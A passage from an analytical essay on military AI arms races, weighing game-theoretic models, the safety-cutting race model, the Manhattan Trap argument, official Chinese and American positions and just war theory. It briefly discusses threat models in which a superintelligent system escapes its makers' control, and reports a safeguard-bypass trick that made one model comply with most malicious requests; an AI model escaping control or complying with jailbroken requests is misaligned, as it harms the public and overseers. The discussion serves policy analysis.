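"Necessary" means something different in each game. In the stag hunt, a state races only because it fears the other will. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would race even against a rival it knew to be holding back, so its reason cannot be fear of the rival's present programme. A government that says it arms only because its rival does is describing a stag hunt, and it ought to be willing to stop if it could be sure the rival would stop too. If it would continue anyway, either it wants the lead for its own sake or it doubts that the rival's restraint will last. That doubt can be reasonable, because leaders cannot bind their successors.

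Modeling military competition as a single choice also exaggerates the incentive to race. Jervis notes that when the same players expect to keep meeting indefinitely, even the prisoner's dilemma resembles the stag hunt, since a state that cheats loses the other's cooperation later. Military competition usually lasts for decades. The exception would be a weapon so powerful that the first state to get it would never have to compete again.

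### What evidence could tell the games apart?

Nobody can measure these payoffs, but some facts bear on them, such as how long a lead lasts. If Scharre is right that the leading laboratories are only months apart and that armed forces take years to use their work, a state that races alone won't keep its advantage for long. Its payoff would then be closer to 2.5 than to 4.

Whether a state needs to race also depends on how much it would suffer if it held back and its rival didn't. Jervis thinks this fear drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and he quotes Adam Smith's remark that "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation". When American officials argued over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe almost certain. The United States built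 the bomb, so the disagreement was never tested. With military AI, governments could investigate the question without actually holding back, by running exercises in which one side gets the new software a year late and seeing whether it loses battles or the war.

A government could also test whether its rival responds to restraint by delaying one visible programme for six months, announcing the delay, and watching what the rival does. But Montgomery's *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (2006) gives reasons to expect little from small gestures. If defence has the advantage, all states, including greedy ones, buy defensive weapons, so buying them doesn't reveal a state's motives and only a large concession will convince a rival. Montgomery concludes that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when attack and defence are equally strong and use different weapons.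 Military AI often doesn't meet the second condition, because the same software can be used for both attack and defence.

Finally, a government can examine its own preferences. President Trump's promise of American superiority implies that the United States wants the box marked 4. A Chinese planner who reads it has some reason to think he is in a prisoner's dilemma, even if most American officials would settle for 3.

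In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) explains why policy towards China and Russia should depend on whether they are greedy or insecure. The standard advice for dealing with greedy states is to strengthen American military advantages and show resolve, but if China and Russia are insecure, these steps may feed the fear that makes them arm.

### How a race wears down safety

So far, the harm from racing has been treated as a fixed number, but part of the danger is that competitors choose to work less carefully so they can go faster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model of this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a paper for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

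In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

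A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, the ceiling on capability. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to the team, where *e* is the level of enmity. But with *n* teams, it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and the cut makes those wins riskier. The team stops cutting when the gain and the loss are equal, at *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*). (If this exceeds 1, the team chooses complete safety.) Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more competitors or more enmity. They take more precautions when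 the ceiling on capability is higher, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by cutting safety.

Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. For two teams with full enmity and *μ* = 2, the paper's formulas put that risk at zero if no team knows any capabilities, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and about 42 per cent if everybody knows everything. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that can see a rival just behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Halving the enmity lowers the risk with full information to about 23 per cent. Adding a third team, again with full enmity, raises the risk when no team knows any capabilities from zero to 33 per cent.

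Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, which occurs when enmity and the ceiling on capability are both low. In that case, it is safer for each team to know every team's strength than to know only its own, though it is always safest if no team knows even its own.

If anything like this holds for armed forces, an accurate intelligence report that a rival has nearly caught up can be dangerous, because the leading side learns that caution may now lose it the race. But the model doesn't show whether a state has to race, since its teams have no way to decline. It also assumes that there is one winner and one prize, and that any disaster hurts everyone equally. But a navy still benefits from a working missile defence if it gets one a year after its rival, and if it rushes out a faulty one, the people near the ship bear most of the risk.

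Armstrong and colleagues suggest that secrecy can sometimes make a race safer but can also make agreements harder to reach. A state that is already racing can be tempted to cut corners if it knows exactly how strong its rival is, but it may be able to stop racing if it knows the rival is keeping a promise. Good inspectors would therefore report whether a state is keeping its promise and reveal as little as possible about its strength.

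### When winning is the danger

The idea of a winner-take-all race fits artificial superintelligence better than it fits drones. Artificial superintelligence is AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. A navy does not need it to arm a ship, but it gives the necessity argument its most extreme form, because advocates of that argument think whoever builds superintelligence first could dominate everyone else. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence, a less demanding goal.

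*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the racers' own assumptions to argue against racing. It assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent, and that states are rational, understand the stakes and put their own survival first. It argues that under these assumptions, a state that races faces three successive dangers.

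Racing may start a war. China would have to regard an American AI project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Some strategists propose using the threat of such sabotage as a deterrent. China might not attack if it didn't understand the stakes, but then it would not be racing either. The United States could try to keep its progress secret, but even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union, and spies could steal the results. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time for safety.

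If the project survives, its makers may lose control of the system they build. A system that could defeat every other army could also defeat theirs. It would give them a decisive lead only if its abilities grew very fast, which would leave them little time to learn how to control it.

Even if the few people in charge of the system keep control of it, they would have the same advantage over their own country's courts, legislature and soldiers as over foreign enemies, so a country that raced to protect liberal democracy could lose it at home.

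Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. Restraint therefore has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance that the rival also restrains itself exceeds one ninth. This is why they think inspection could be far from perfect and still be enough.

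The low threshold depends on a debatable number. The payoff for being left behind is 0, hardly worse than the 1 for racing together, but if superintelligence puts every other state at its owner's mercy, being left behind should be a catastrophe. Changing the 0 to −8 raises the threshold to just over half. Katzke and Futerman could answer that a mutual race is nearly as catastrophic, since it is likely to end in war, loss of control or defeat. Changing the payoff for racing together to −7 brings the threshold back down to one ninth. So the argument works only if leaders believe that racing together is almost as bad as being left behind, and leaders who trust their own engineers may not believe that.

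They give an example of how a rational government could still go ahead. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of its system, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it regards a Chinese system as no better than a loss of control, it will build. The example assumes that the 20 per cent is fixed. An agreement that brought that chance below 10 per cent would reverse the choice.

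Much less of this applies to ordinary military AI. Software that steers a drone or sorts satellite images does not threaten to disarm a nuclear power, so China is unlikely to bomb an American factory over it. A faulty drone swarm may kill many people, but it won't overthrow the state that launched it. However, the case for racing is also weaker. If a lead in drones is not decisive, a country can survive coming second, and its government cannot justify buying drones by citing the stakes of superintelligence.

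The optimism about inspection applies least to ordinary military AI. A superintelligence project would probably need enormous new data centres, which satellites can see, and the rest of the economy would not depend on it until it succeeded. Ordinary military AI runs on much the same chips and models as civilian software, inside weapons whose details states keep secret. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare because inspection open enough to prove that a state is complying may also show its enemy how to attack it. Katzke and Futerman draw on this explanation, conclude that arms control for AI in general is "unlikely to succeed", and suggest separate agreements for particular systems such as autonomous drones.

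### Talking a race into being

If so much depends on what each state expects of the other, then what they say in public matters too. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can do harm even if no race is under way. Such talk encourages governments to expect the worst of each other, makes cooperation on safety harder, and can help start the race it describes.

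The stag hunt shows how this could happen. If the threshold is two thirds, a state that thinks its rival is 70 per cent likely to show restraint should hold back. If a few speeches about winning lower that estimate to 60 per cent, it should race. The rival then sees it racing, concludes that its own worries were justified, and races too. Neither government wanted this outcome or behaved irrationally. Hostile talk may also increase what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, making each side more willing to skip tests.

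Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the evidence for a Chinese race towards artificial general intelligence was weak, and that American talk of one risked making it real. This does not settle whether China is racing to build drones, where the evidence of a race is better.

The claim about rhetoric is plausible but hard to prove. Governments tend to talk loudest about a race when they are already spending on one, so it is hard to tell how much the talk adds. The alarming talk is also sometimes true. British leaders in the 1930s were inclined to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their views about the causes of the First World War. Jervis writes that their policy was well designed for a Germany content with the status quo, and that it helped to destroy Europe. Anyone who asks officials to stop talking about a race should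 be able to say what evidence would convince them that the rival is racing.

### If the rival cannot be trusted

In *Realists as Idealists*, a critique of Glaser's theory, Mearsheimer (2011) denies, as an offensive realist, that states can meaningfully signal their intentions. But he sets that objection aside to make another, which works even if Glaser is right about how rational states should behave.

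Glaser believes that great powers have often acted recklessly. So the first state to follow his advice would be practising restraint among reckless states. Such states are hard to deter, because they sometimes start wars they are bound to lose. Allies may not arrive in time. Mearsheimer concludes that a state in this position should try to be by far the strongest, take risks to stay that way, and treat preventive war against a rising power as a serious option.

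This is a strong argument against disarming unilaterally but a weaker one for racing, because it gives little support to premise 3, that building will reduce the danger. Mearsheimer concedes that if the cautious state goes on the offensive, its reckless rivals will probably feel more threatened and respond more aggressively. He thinks the cautious state may sometimes have to take that risk anyway.

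A strategist in Beijing could also read his article, decide that the United States is the reckless power, and recommend that China strike early or seek preponderance, which only one of the two countries can have.

Offensive realists also warn that inspection may fail. How much this matters depends on how often it fails. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a state that races alone gets 4. Suppose that inspectors have a three-in-four chance of catching it early enough for the other side to catch up, in which case both states get 2. A cheat can then expect 2.5 instead of 4, and the state it tries to cheat can expect 1.75 instead of 1. Restraint becomes the better choice once the chance that the rival restrains exceeds one third. But if inspectors would catch fewer than half of all cheats, which is quite possible for software hidden inside drones, each state still does better by racing, whatever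 its rival does.

A state can also make itself harder to hurt. Jervis observes that a state that can withstand being cheated can wait to see what its rival does instead of acting on the first ambiguous sign of danger. In the stag hunt above, raising the payoff for being left behind from 1 to 1.5 lowers the threshold for restraint from two thirds to a half. But a state that seeks safety by becoming stronger than everyone else frightens its neighbours and recreates the problem. Hardened networks and defences against drones would alarm them less than an attack swarm.

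Such a state could continue its research and train its crews to fight swarms, while offering not to deploy its own swarm as long as its rival held back too. If the rival cheated, the state would lose the months it took to notice and respond. A country protected by an ocean and nuclear weapons could probably bear that loss, but it might not be able to in a war over Taiwan.

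## Does it matter morally which state wins?

A Chinese official could use the necessity argument word for word. Supporters of an American lead also argue that whoever leads in military AI will have power over everyone else, and that the world would be worse off if the leader were China or Russia. The official could not use this second argument as easily. If it is right, the United States is justified in racing even when its own survival is not at stake.

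### The case for a democratic lead

In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska argue that Silicon Valley's engineers have an "affirmative obligation" to help defend the nation and preserve the "fragile" advantage that the United States and its allies hold over their adversaries. Their moral reason is that the protection of individual rights against the state took its modern shape in the West, and that Silicon Valley could not have risen without it. Karp is the chief executive of Palantir, the company that took over Project Maven, and Zamiska is its head of corporate affairs.

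In a Semafor excerpt, Karp and Zamiska grant that the United States is "far from perfect" but ask readers to remember how high a standard it has already set. They think free societies need hard power as well as moral appeal, and that hard power in this century "will be built on software". Elsewhere they call for a new Manhattan Project to build AI weapons, and say that American supremacy has helped preserve "nearly a century" without a war between great powers. The Second World War ended eighty years before they wrote, and American and Chinese troops later fought each other in Korea. According to Review of Democracy's *America's Discontent with Democracy* (2025), they want America and its allies to keep exclusive control of the most advanced AI weapons.

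Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, makes a more detailed case in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He expects AI to soon amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of whom could work on strategy, drone production or weapons research. He thinks an army facing a rival three years ahead in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He proposes that democracies form a coalition that shares advanced chips among its members, denies them to adversaries, and makes enough drones and cyberdefences to protect every member. Members would have to renounce AI-powered repression, and other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards.

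He also worries that AI could make tyranny permanent. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the month before, explains how this could happen. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, which has limited how much of either they could do, but powerful AI may remove that limit.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already put the argument more starkly in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He held that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, that China could compete for it, and that the free world needed a healthy lead, partly to have time for safety. In an interview that Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), quotes, he said the contest would decide "whether liberal democracy survives, whether the CCP survives". (The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party.)

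Some of these writers stand to gain from the race they recommend. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Palantir has won contracts worth up to $10 billion. This financial interest is a reason to check their premises carefully, but it doesn't show that any of them is false.

### China's official case

The Chinese government says nobody should seek that kind of lead. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) calls on countries, especially major ones, to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage". It says countries may strengthen their legitimate defences, but must keep weapons under human control and never use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. It also opposes "drawing ideological lines" in technology, which Amodei's coalition would do. The ministry repeated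 much of this to the United Nations in *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), and added that a state enhancing its defences should not undermine "the legitimate security interests of others".

In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), China's State Council Information Office accuses "a certain country", almost certainly the United States, of seeking "absolute strategic superiority" by expanding its armaments and provoking confrontation between blocs. In March 2026 the Chinese defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, responded to reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted access to American companies' AI. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* quotes him as opposing the use of a lead in AI "to pursue absolute military dominance".

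Both sides could obey China's rule at the same time. But one would also expect this rule from a power that is behind, and some Chinese officers have described a different aim. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who called the use of AI in warfare a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. The official wording would allow that, because a state could be well ahead of its rivals and still deny that its advantage was "absolute". And a promise to respect the territory of other countries does not cover Taiwan, which Beijing does not regard as another country.

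China's fear of falling behind looks genuine, however. Kania (2020), writing for the Brookings Institution, cites an official Chinese defence paper of 2019 that warned of "technology surprise and a growing technological generation gap". But outsiders can't check whether China arms only out of fear. A University of Technology Sydney analysis (UTS, 2025) places China's latest white paper in a Chinese tradition of putting military modernisation and secrecy ahead of reassuring others.

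### Four premises and the evidence for them

The argument for an American lead depends on four claims:

1. The United States and its allies have better political systems than China and Russia.
2. A state that leads in military AI can turn its lead into lasting influence.
3. The United States would use that influence well.
4. Racing raises the chance of an American lead by more than it raises the dangers that everyone shares.

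The claim about political systems is the easiest to defend. Americans can vote out their president, sue their government and read about its weapons programmes in the newspapers, while Chinese citizens have no comparable way to remove Xi. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications to repress people on a scale that officers could not have managed without these tools. It is not impartial to dismiss these differences because America also has faults.

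But freedom at home doesn't guarantee restraint abroad. Athens was a democracy when it killed the men of Melos. China's last full-scale war was with Vietnam in 1979, and the United States has fought several since then. Some of those wars may have been justified, and China's threats against Taiwan count against it, but a comparison of foreign policies is much closer than a comparison of prisons. (Russia does badly on both, since it is authoritarian and invaded Ukraine.)

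The people China is most likely to repress with AI live in China, and an American lead in drones would not free them. An American lead could help people elsewhere by deterring an invasion or by giving governments an alternative to Chinese surveillance technology, which Anthropic says has already helped autocrats stifle dissent. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reported that Amodei has gone further and advocated using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese leader who reads that has good reason to see an American lead as a threat to his government, and to compete harder.

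Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that the best American models were at least several months ahead, and thought that tighter export controls and other measures might extend this lead to between 12 and 24 months. It cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. So the United States may well be able to stay ahead, but even the longest lead that Anthropic hopes for is shorter than the three-year gap in Amodei's example of the swordsmen.

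Scharre thinks armed forces are slow to adopt better models, but Anthropic says a government could deploy a new targeting or swarming capability "in weeks, not years". They could both be right, because an army can update the software on drones it already owns much faster than it can buy drones and retrain crews.

History gives some reason to doubt that a lead in weapons brings lasting influence. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, yet it could not stop the Soviet Union from installing communist governments in Eastern Europe or blockading Berlin. Anthropic can reply that AI differs from nuclear weapons in this respect. It expects AI models to help build their successors, so that an advantage in computing power grows into a durable lead. This may be true of the most advanced models, though it is harder to see how it would apply to a particular swarm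 or missile defence. Anthropic itself also warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. If there is no finish line, the United States has to keep renewing its lead and runs the risks of racing each time.

### Would the better side use its lead well?

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk", as Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world* (2026) reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a leading advocate of democracies staying ahead in AI, yet he did not trust the United States, the leading democracy, with two of the most important uses of his own product.

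The Pentagon's defenders can answer that in a democracy, elected officials should decide how the army fights, not company executives. That is a reasonable answer, especially as Amodei himself counts AI companies among the dangers, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But it means the safeguards have to come from law, and Amodei thinks existing law is not fully equipped to provide them. He wants autonomous weapons to respond to court orders and legislation as well as to commanders, perhaps through an off switch controlled by judges or a legal panel. He also wants a ban on using them at home, because an army of drones might obey an unlawful order that human soldiers would refuse.

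These are only proposals, and the build-up is going ahead without them. Karp and Zamiska's appeal to America's high standard doesn't make up for their absence. A country's past conduct is some evidence of how it will behave with more power, but the habits and institutions that restrained it depended partly on soldiers who could refuse orders. The government that builds the drones will also pass them on to later governments, whose aims nobody can know.

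### What racing adds to the danger

Supporters of a lead often argue that it would make AI safer. Much like Armstrong and colleagues, Anthropic expects a close race to weaken safety, and it also expects such a race to make governments hesitate to regulate. It also thinks the more careful side should lead. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. When American government testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

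That is decent evidence about companies, but not much evidence about armed forces. An army can put a carefully tested model into a drone and then rush the drone into service. A lead also improves safety only if the leading state uses some of it for testing, and a state that wants to widen its lead will be reluctant to do that.

Safety measures may slow the United States only a little, however. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the main safety proposals would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. This is a rough guess about civilian laboratories. If it is even nearly right, the United States can test its systems and keep its lead, so wanting the better side to win is no reason to skip the tests.

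A simple calculation shows how much depends on the rival's reaction. Suppose we count a disaster as 0, an American lead as 1 and a Chinese lead as 0.5, equivalent to an enmity of 0.5 in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Suppose also that without a race, the risk of disaster is 5 per cent, and that if no disaster happens, the United States has a 60 per cent chance of leading. The expected value without a race is then 0.95 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.76.

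If racing raises the chance of an American lead to 80 per cent, the sum in brackets rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and racing is worthwhile as long as the risk of disaster stays below about 16 per cent. If China speeds up in response and the chance rises only to 65 per cent, that limit falls to about 8 per cent. The limit also depends on how bad a Chinese lead would be. Valuing a Chinese lead at 0.9 instead of 0.5 lowers the limit to about 7 per cent, even if racing raises the chance of an American lead to 80 per cent.

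If the United States tried to pull ahead, China would probably speed up. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, told a conference in Malaysia that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). Gao does not speak for the government, but if Beijing agrees with him, an American attempt to pull ahead could produce the close race that Anthropic wants to avoid.

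### What if both sides think they are better?

The Chinese government also sees China as a force for good, and writes in its white paper that the country "has been and will always be a builder of world peace". If each state may decide for itself that it is the better side, both may seek superiority. The principle meant to justify an American lead would then justify an unending race instead.

Karp or Amodei could answer that the principle permits only the side that really *is* better, just as a man who wrongly believes a car is his has no right to drive it away. This is correct, but leaders can only act on what they believe, so a principle that each government applies to itself will in practice permit both to race.

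Philosophers have long disagreed about a similar question concerning soldiers. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer argued that soldiers on both sides of a war have an equal right to kill each other, even if only one side has a just cause, which he called the moral equality of soldiers. A soldier who takes up arms becomes dangerous to the enemy and so loses the protection that civilians keep. He usually did not choose the war, may have had no real choice about fighting, and tends to believe what his government tells him about it. Walzer therefore holds the leaders who began an unjust war guilty of a crime, but not a private who fights in it and respects the rules.

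Jeff McMahan, in *Killing in War* (2009), denied that soldiers are equals in this way. He argued that people do not lose their right to life by defending themselves against a wrongful attack. If a bank robber draws a gun and a guard aims at him, the robber cannot justify shooting the guard as self-defence. By the same reasoning, a soldier who helps to invade a country wrongs the defenders he kills, even if he never harms a civilian. Fear or ignorance may excuse the killing without justifying it.

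Walzer and McMahan were arguing about who may kill in a war, so their views apply only imperfectly to states that buy weapons in peacetime. Walzer treats soldiers as equals because they did not decide to go to war. His argument shows at most that a Chinese drone operator is no more of a criminal than an American one. It can't show that the United States and China have an equal right to arm, because presidents do decide whether to go to war.

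McMahan's view is easier to extend. It implies that a state has a right to arm itself to resist a wrongful attack, but not to commit one. That right depends on the state's cause, not its political system. Stalin's Soviet Union had a just cause when Germany invaded it in 1941, and a democracy can have an unjust one. The United States would therefore have to show that its build-up responds to a threatened wrong, such as an invasion of Taiwan. Such a threat would justify the weapons needed to defend the island, which may be far fewer than superiority would require.

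McMahan also separated the morality of war from its laws. He thought the law should, at least for now, give soldiers on both sides the same rights, because each side believes it is just and no impartial court can settle the matter. If the law gave extra rights to the just side, both would claim them. For the same reason, an exception for the better side would be useless in a treaty on military AI. An engineer deciding whose weapons to build does not face this problem, and may reasonably ask which government is more likely to misuse them.

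### When equal treatment is unfair

In September 1991 the United Nations Security Council banned arms sales to all of Yugoslavia. When war reached Bosnia the next year, the ban applied equally to both sides. The Bosnian Serb forces had inherited much of the Yugoslav army's heavy weaponry, while the Bosnian government had very little. The ban therefore helped the Bosnian Serb forces, who were besieging Sarajevo and driving people from their homes.

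Defenders of a democratic lead can fairly say that their critics also risk a mistake, that of overlooking moral differences between states. It would be wrong to treat Ukraine's drones and Russia's as morally alike because both sides are arming, or to trust a government that jails its critics as much as one that critics can take to court. These differences justify helping a victim of aggression to arm, demanding more inspection of a secretive state, and refusing to sell that state chips that would go into weapons. Business Standard's *China Defence Minister Dong Jun urges nations to step up AI oversight* reports that at least seven university laboratories that support China's armed forces have tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips. A government can refuse to sell them the chips without believing that Chinese people matter less.

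The same differences do not justify fielding a weapon before testing it, since a faulty drone is just as dangerous when a democracy launches it. They are also a poor reason to refuse a limit that binds both sides. The worse a government thinks its rival is, the more it should value a limit on that rival's weapons, provided that inspectors can detect cheating. If it refuses because it expects the rival to cheat, that objection does not depend on its own virtues.

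### The countries in between

Most people live outside the United States, China and Russia, and whichever state led would have influence over them. People in Kenya or Peru can't help vote an American president out of office, as voters in Ohio can. Democracy still gives foreigners some protection, mainly through citizens who care what happens to them, but much less than a vote would.

Amodei sees "no justification" for using fully autonomous weapons against Americans but accepts that there is a legitimate case for using them against foreign adversaries, and gives the Russian invasion of Ukraine as an example. The distinction makes sense, because repelling an invasion is different from policing citizens. But a farmer in Yemen whom such a weapon might mistake for a fighter has no vote in America and little hope of getting an American judge to order it switched off.

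Amodei wants to make his coalition as attractive as possible, and "the costs of remaining outside it clear". Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and he hopes the whole world will eventually join. But a poor country that needs chips might find it hard to refuse, so joining would not show that it wanted America to lead.

China is courting many of the same countries. In June 2026 a foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said that AI "should not be owned by major countries" (Global Times, *AI should not be owned by major countries*, 2026). Beijing promotes open models that are cheaper and slightly less advanced, and its defence minister has promised more cooperation on military equipment. These offers can create dependence too, since a country that relies on Chinese weapons will be more reluctant to defy Beijing.

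The governments of Japan, Poland and Taiwan have good reasons to prefer an American lead, because each has China or Russia as a neighbour. Many other governments want limits on autonomous weapons whichever state is ahead. Peter Quaranto, writing for Notre Dame's Kroc Institute, counts more than 120 countries that have endorsed the goal of a treaty to prohibit and regulate these weapons. The United States is among a small group of powerful countries that oppose even discussing one, on the grounds that it would be premature or unnecessary. If the United States says that it should lead for the sake of the world, it owes those 120 countries a better reason for opposing the discussion.

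## When does just war theory allow a state to prepare for war with AI?

In 1795, Immanuel Kant proposed that states should in time abolish their standing armies, which he called a "perpetual menace" (quoted in Lubin, *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, 2025). An army that is always ready to fight alarms neighbouring states, which enlarge their own armies in response. Kant saw no natural end to this, and expected the cost to grow until some government started a war to escape it. He also thought that hiring men to kill or be killed treats them as tools. But he did not object to citizens training voluntarily from time to time to defend their country.

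Autonomous weapons would require fewer hired soldiers, so the objection that hiring soldiers treats people as tools applies less to them. But they would still threaten neighbouring states. Citizens who train at weekends need weeks to become an invading army, and neighbours can see them preparing, whereas a warehouse full of attack drones could be ready within hours.

### Criteria written for war

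Kant was unusual in judging armies before they had fought, when the classical just war criteria are hard to apply. Philosophy Now's *Just War Theory*, for example, describes a rule of last resort that permits war only after sincere attempts at a peaceful solution have failed. A government that orders a thousand drones has not gone to war, so it cannot have broken this rule. It also cannot weigh the good its war will do against the harm, because nobody knows which war, if any, the drones will be used in.

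Engineers may make the decisions that matter most before the just war criteria apply. Lubin imagines a drone fleet called Emberstrike, whose designers train it on records of fighting in open countryside. The army sends it to a crowded city, where it flags people mending rooftop aerials as suspicious. The rules require a human to approve each strike, but there are far more alerts than anyone can check, so commanders start approving strikes on trust. The commanders may deserve some blame for the deaths that follow, but those deaths were already likely because of the training data the designers chose years earlier, in peacetime.

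One classical criterion, a reasonable prospect of success, seems to apply before a war begins. In a 2010 talk, the British lawyer Steven Haines inferred from it that every state has a duty to prepare adequately for war. But how much preparation is adequate depends on how well armed the enemy is. Wertheimer, in *Jus Ante Bellum* (2015), points out that the duty would therefore oblige all states to join a perpetual worldwide arms race, and would put weak states in the wrong for being weak. He takes Haines's proposal to be a joke, but some governments use similar reasoning seriously when they say they owe it to their citizens to stay ahead of everyone else.

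### May a state have an army at all?

In the 2000s several writers independently coined the term *jus ante bellum* for the ethics of preparing for war. One of them, the philosopher Harry van der Linden, wanted states to prepare so that they would start only just wars and fight them justly. He proposed five principles of "just military preparedness" in *Barack Obama, Resort to Force, and U.S. Military Hegemony* (2009) and six in *Just Military Preparedness (Jus ante Bellum)* (2010). The first requires a country to shape its armed forces only for just causes, of which he accepts one, protecting people against massive human rights violations by large-scale armed violence. The fifth requires it to balance security against other goods such as health and education. The sixth gives the job of judging whether the country complies to a competent authority with the right intention, in practice the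 country's own legislature.

Van der Linden concluded that the United States met none of the six principles. In the earlier paper he had predicted that the Obama administration would violate all of them because it intended to preserve America's military dominance. His principles would therefore probably allow a ship's missile defences but not a programme aimed at military superiority. In *Drone Warfare and Just War Theory* he used the principles to argue for an international ban on weaponised drones and a treaty against autonomous lethal weapons.

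Ned Dobos raised a more basic doubt in his book *Ethics, Security, and the War-Machine* (2020). Dobos accepts that some wars are just, but he thinks people overlook many of the harms of keeping an army. Training soldiers to kill weakens their aversion to killing. The army may seize power, neighbours may attack out of fear of it, leaders may use it in unjust wars, and military values may spread through civilian life. If these harms are great enough, a country should do without an army even though it might one day have a just cause to fight. The *Introduction* (2021) to a journal symposium on the book calls this the question of whether "warbuilding" is justified, as distinct from making war.

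In the same symposium, Fabre replied in *War, Duties to Protect, and Military Abolitionism* (2021) that a just war is often a way of protecting people to whom we owe protection. Suppose a child is drowning and the only person nearby cannot swim. She has no duty to save the child, because she can't. But if she had good reason to expect such an emergency and could easily have learned to swim, she was wrong not to learn. Similarly, a country that can foresee that it will have a duty to defend people has a duty now to acquire the means. Fabre calls this a prospective duty. It lapses if preparing would demand more of the people doing it than anyone can reasonably ask. Preparing is impermissible if it would impose burdens on third parties that they can't reasonably be expected to bear.

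Fabre answers four of Dobos's five objections. The harm to soldiers makes it wrong to force unwilling recruits into combat units, but an army may still enlist volunteers if it checks that their consent is real and helps them recover their aversion to killing afterwards. The risk of a coup is a strong objection in countries prone to coups, but a much weaker one where civilians firmly control the army. Having an army is unlikely to provoke an attack on a stable Western democracy or a powerful authoritarian state.

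She finds the risk of unjust war harder to answer. She agrees with Dobos that leaders misjudge so often that we should assume any war we are tempted to fight is unjust in some way. She also grants that, other things being equal, it is worse to risk wrongfully harming people than to risk leaving others unprotected. But she replies that other things are seldom equal, because scrapping the army might leave far more people unprotected than keeping it would endanger.

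Fabre does not discuss AI, but her argument bears on it. It supports developing a defence against a foreseeable attack, but not seeking superiority, since a rescuer only needs to swim well enough to reach the child. Her protection for third parties counts against haste, because a faulty missile defence could shoot down a passing airliner. AI also changes the harms and risks that Dobos counts. Drones, unlike soldiers, do not have to be trained to overcome an aversion to killing, but a general with thousands of drones needs fewer willing soldiers for a coup.

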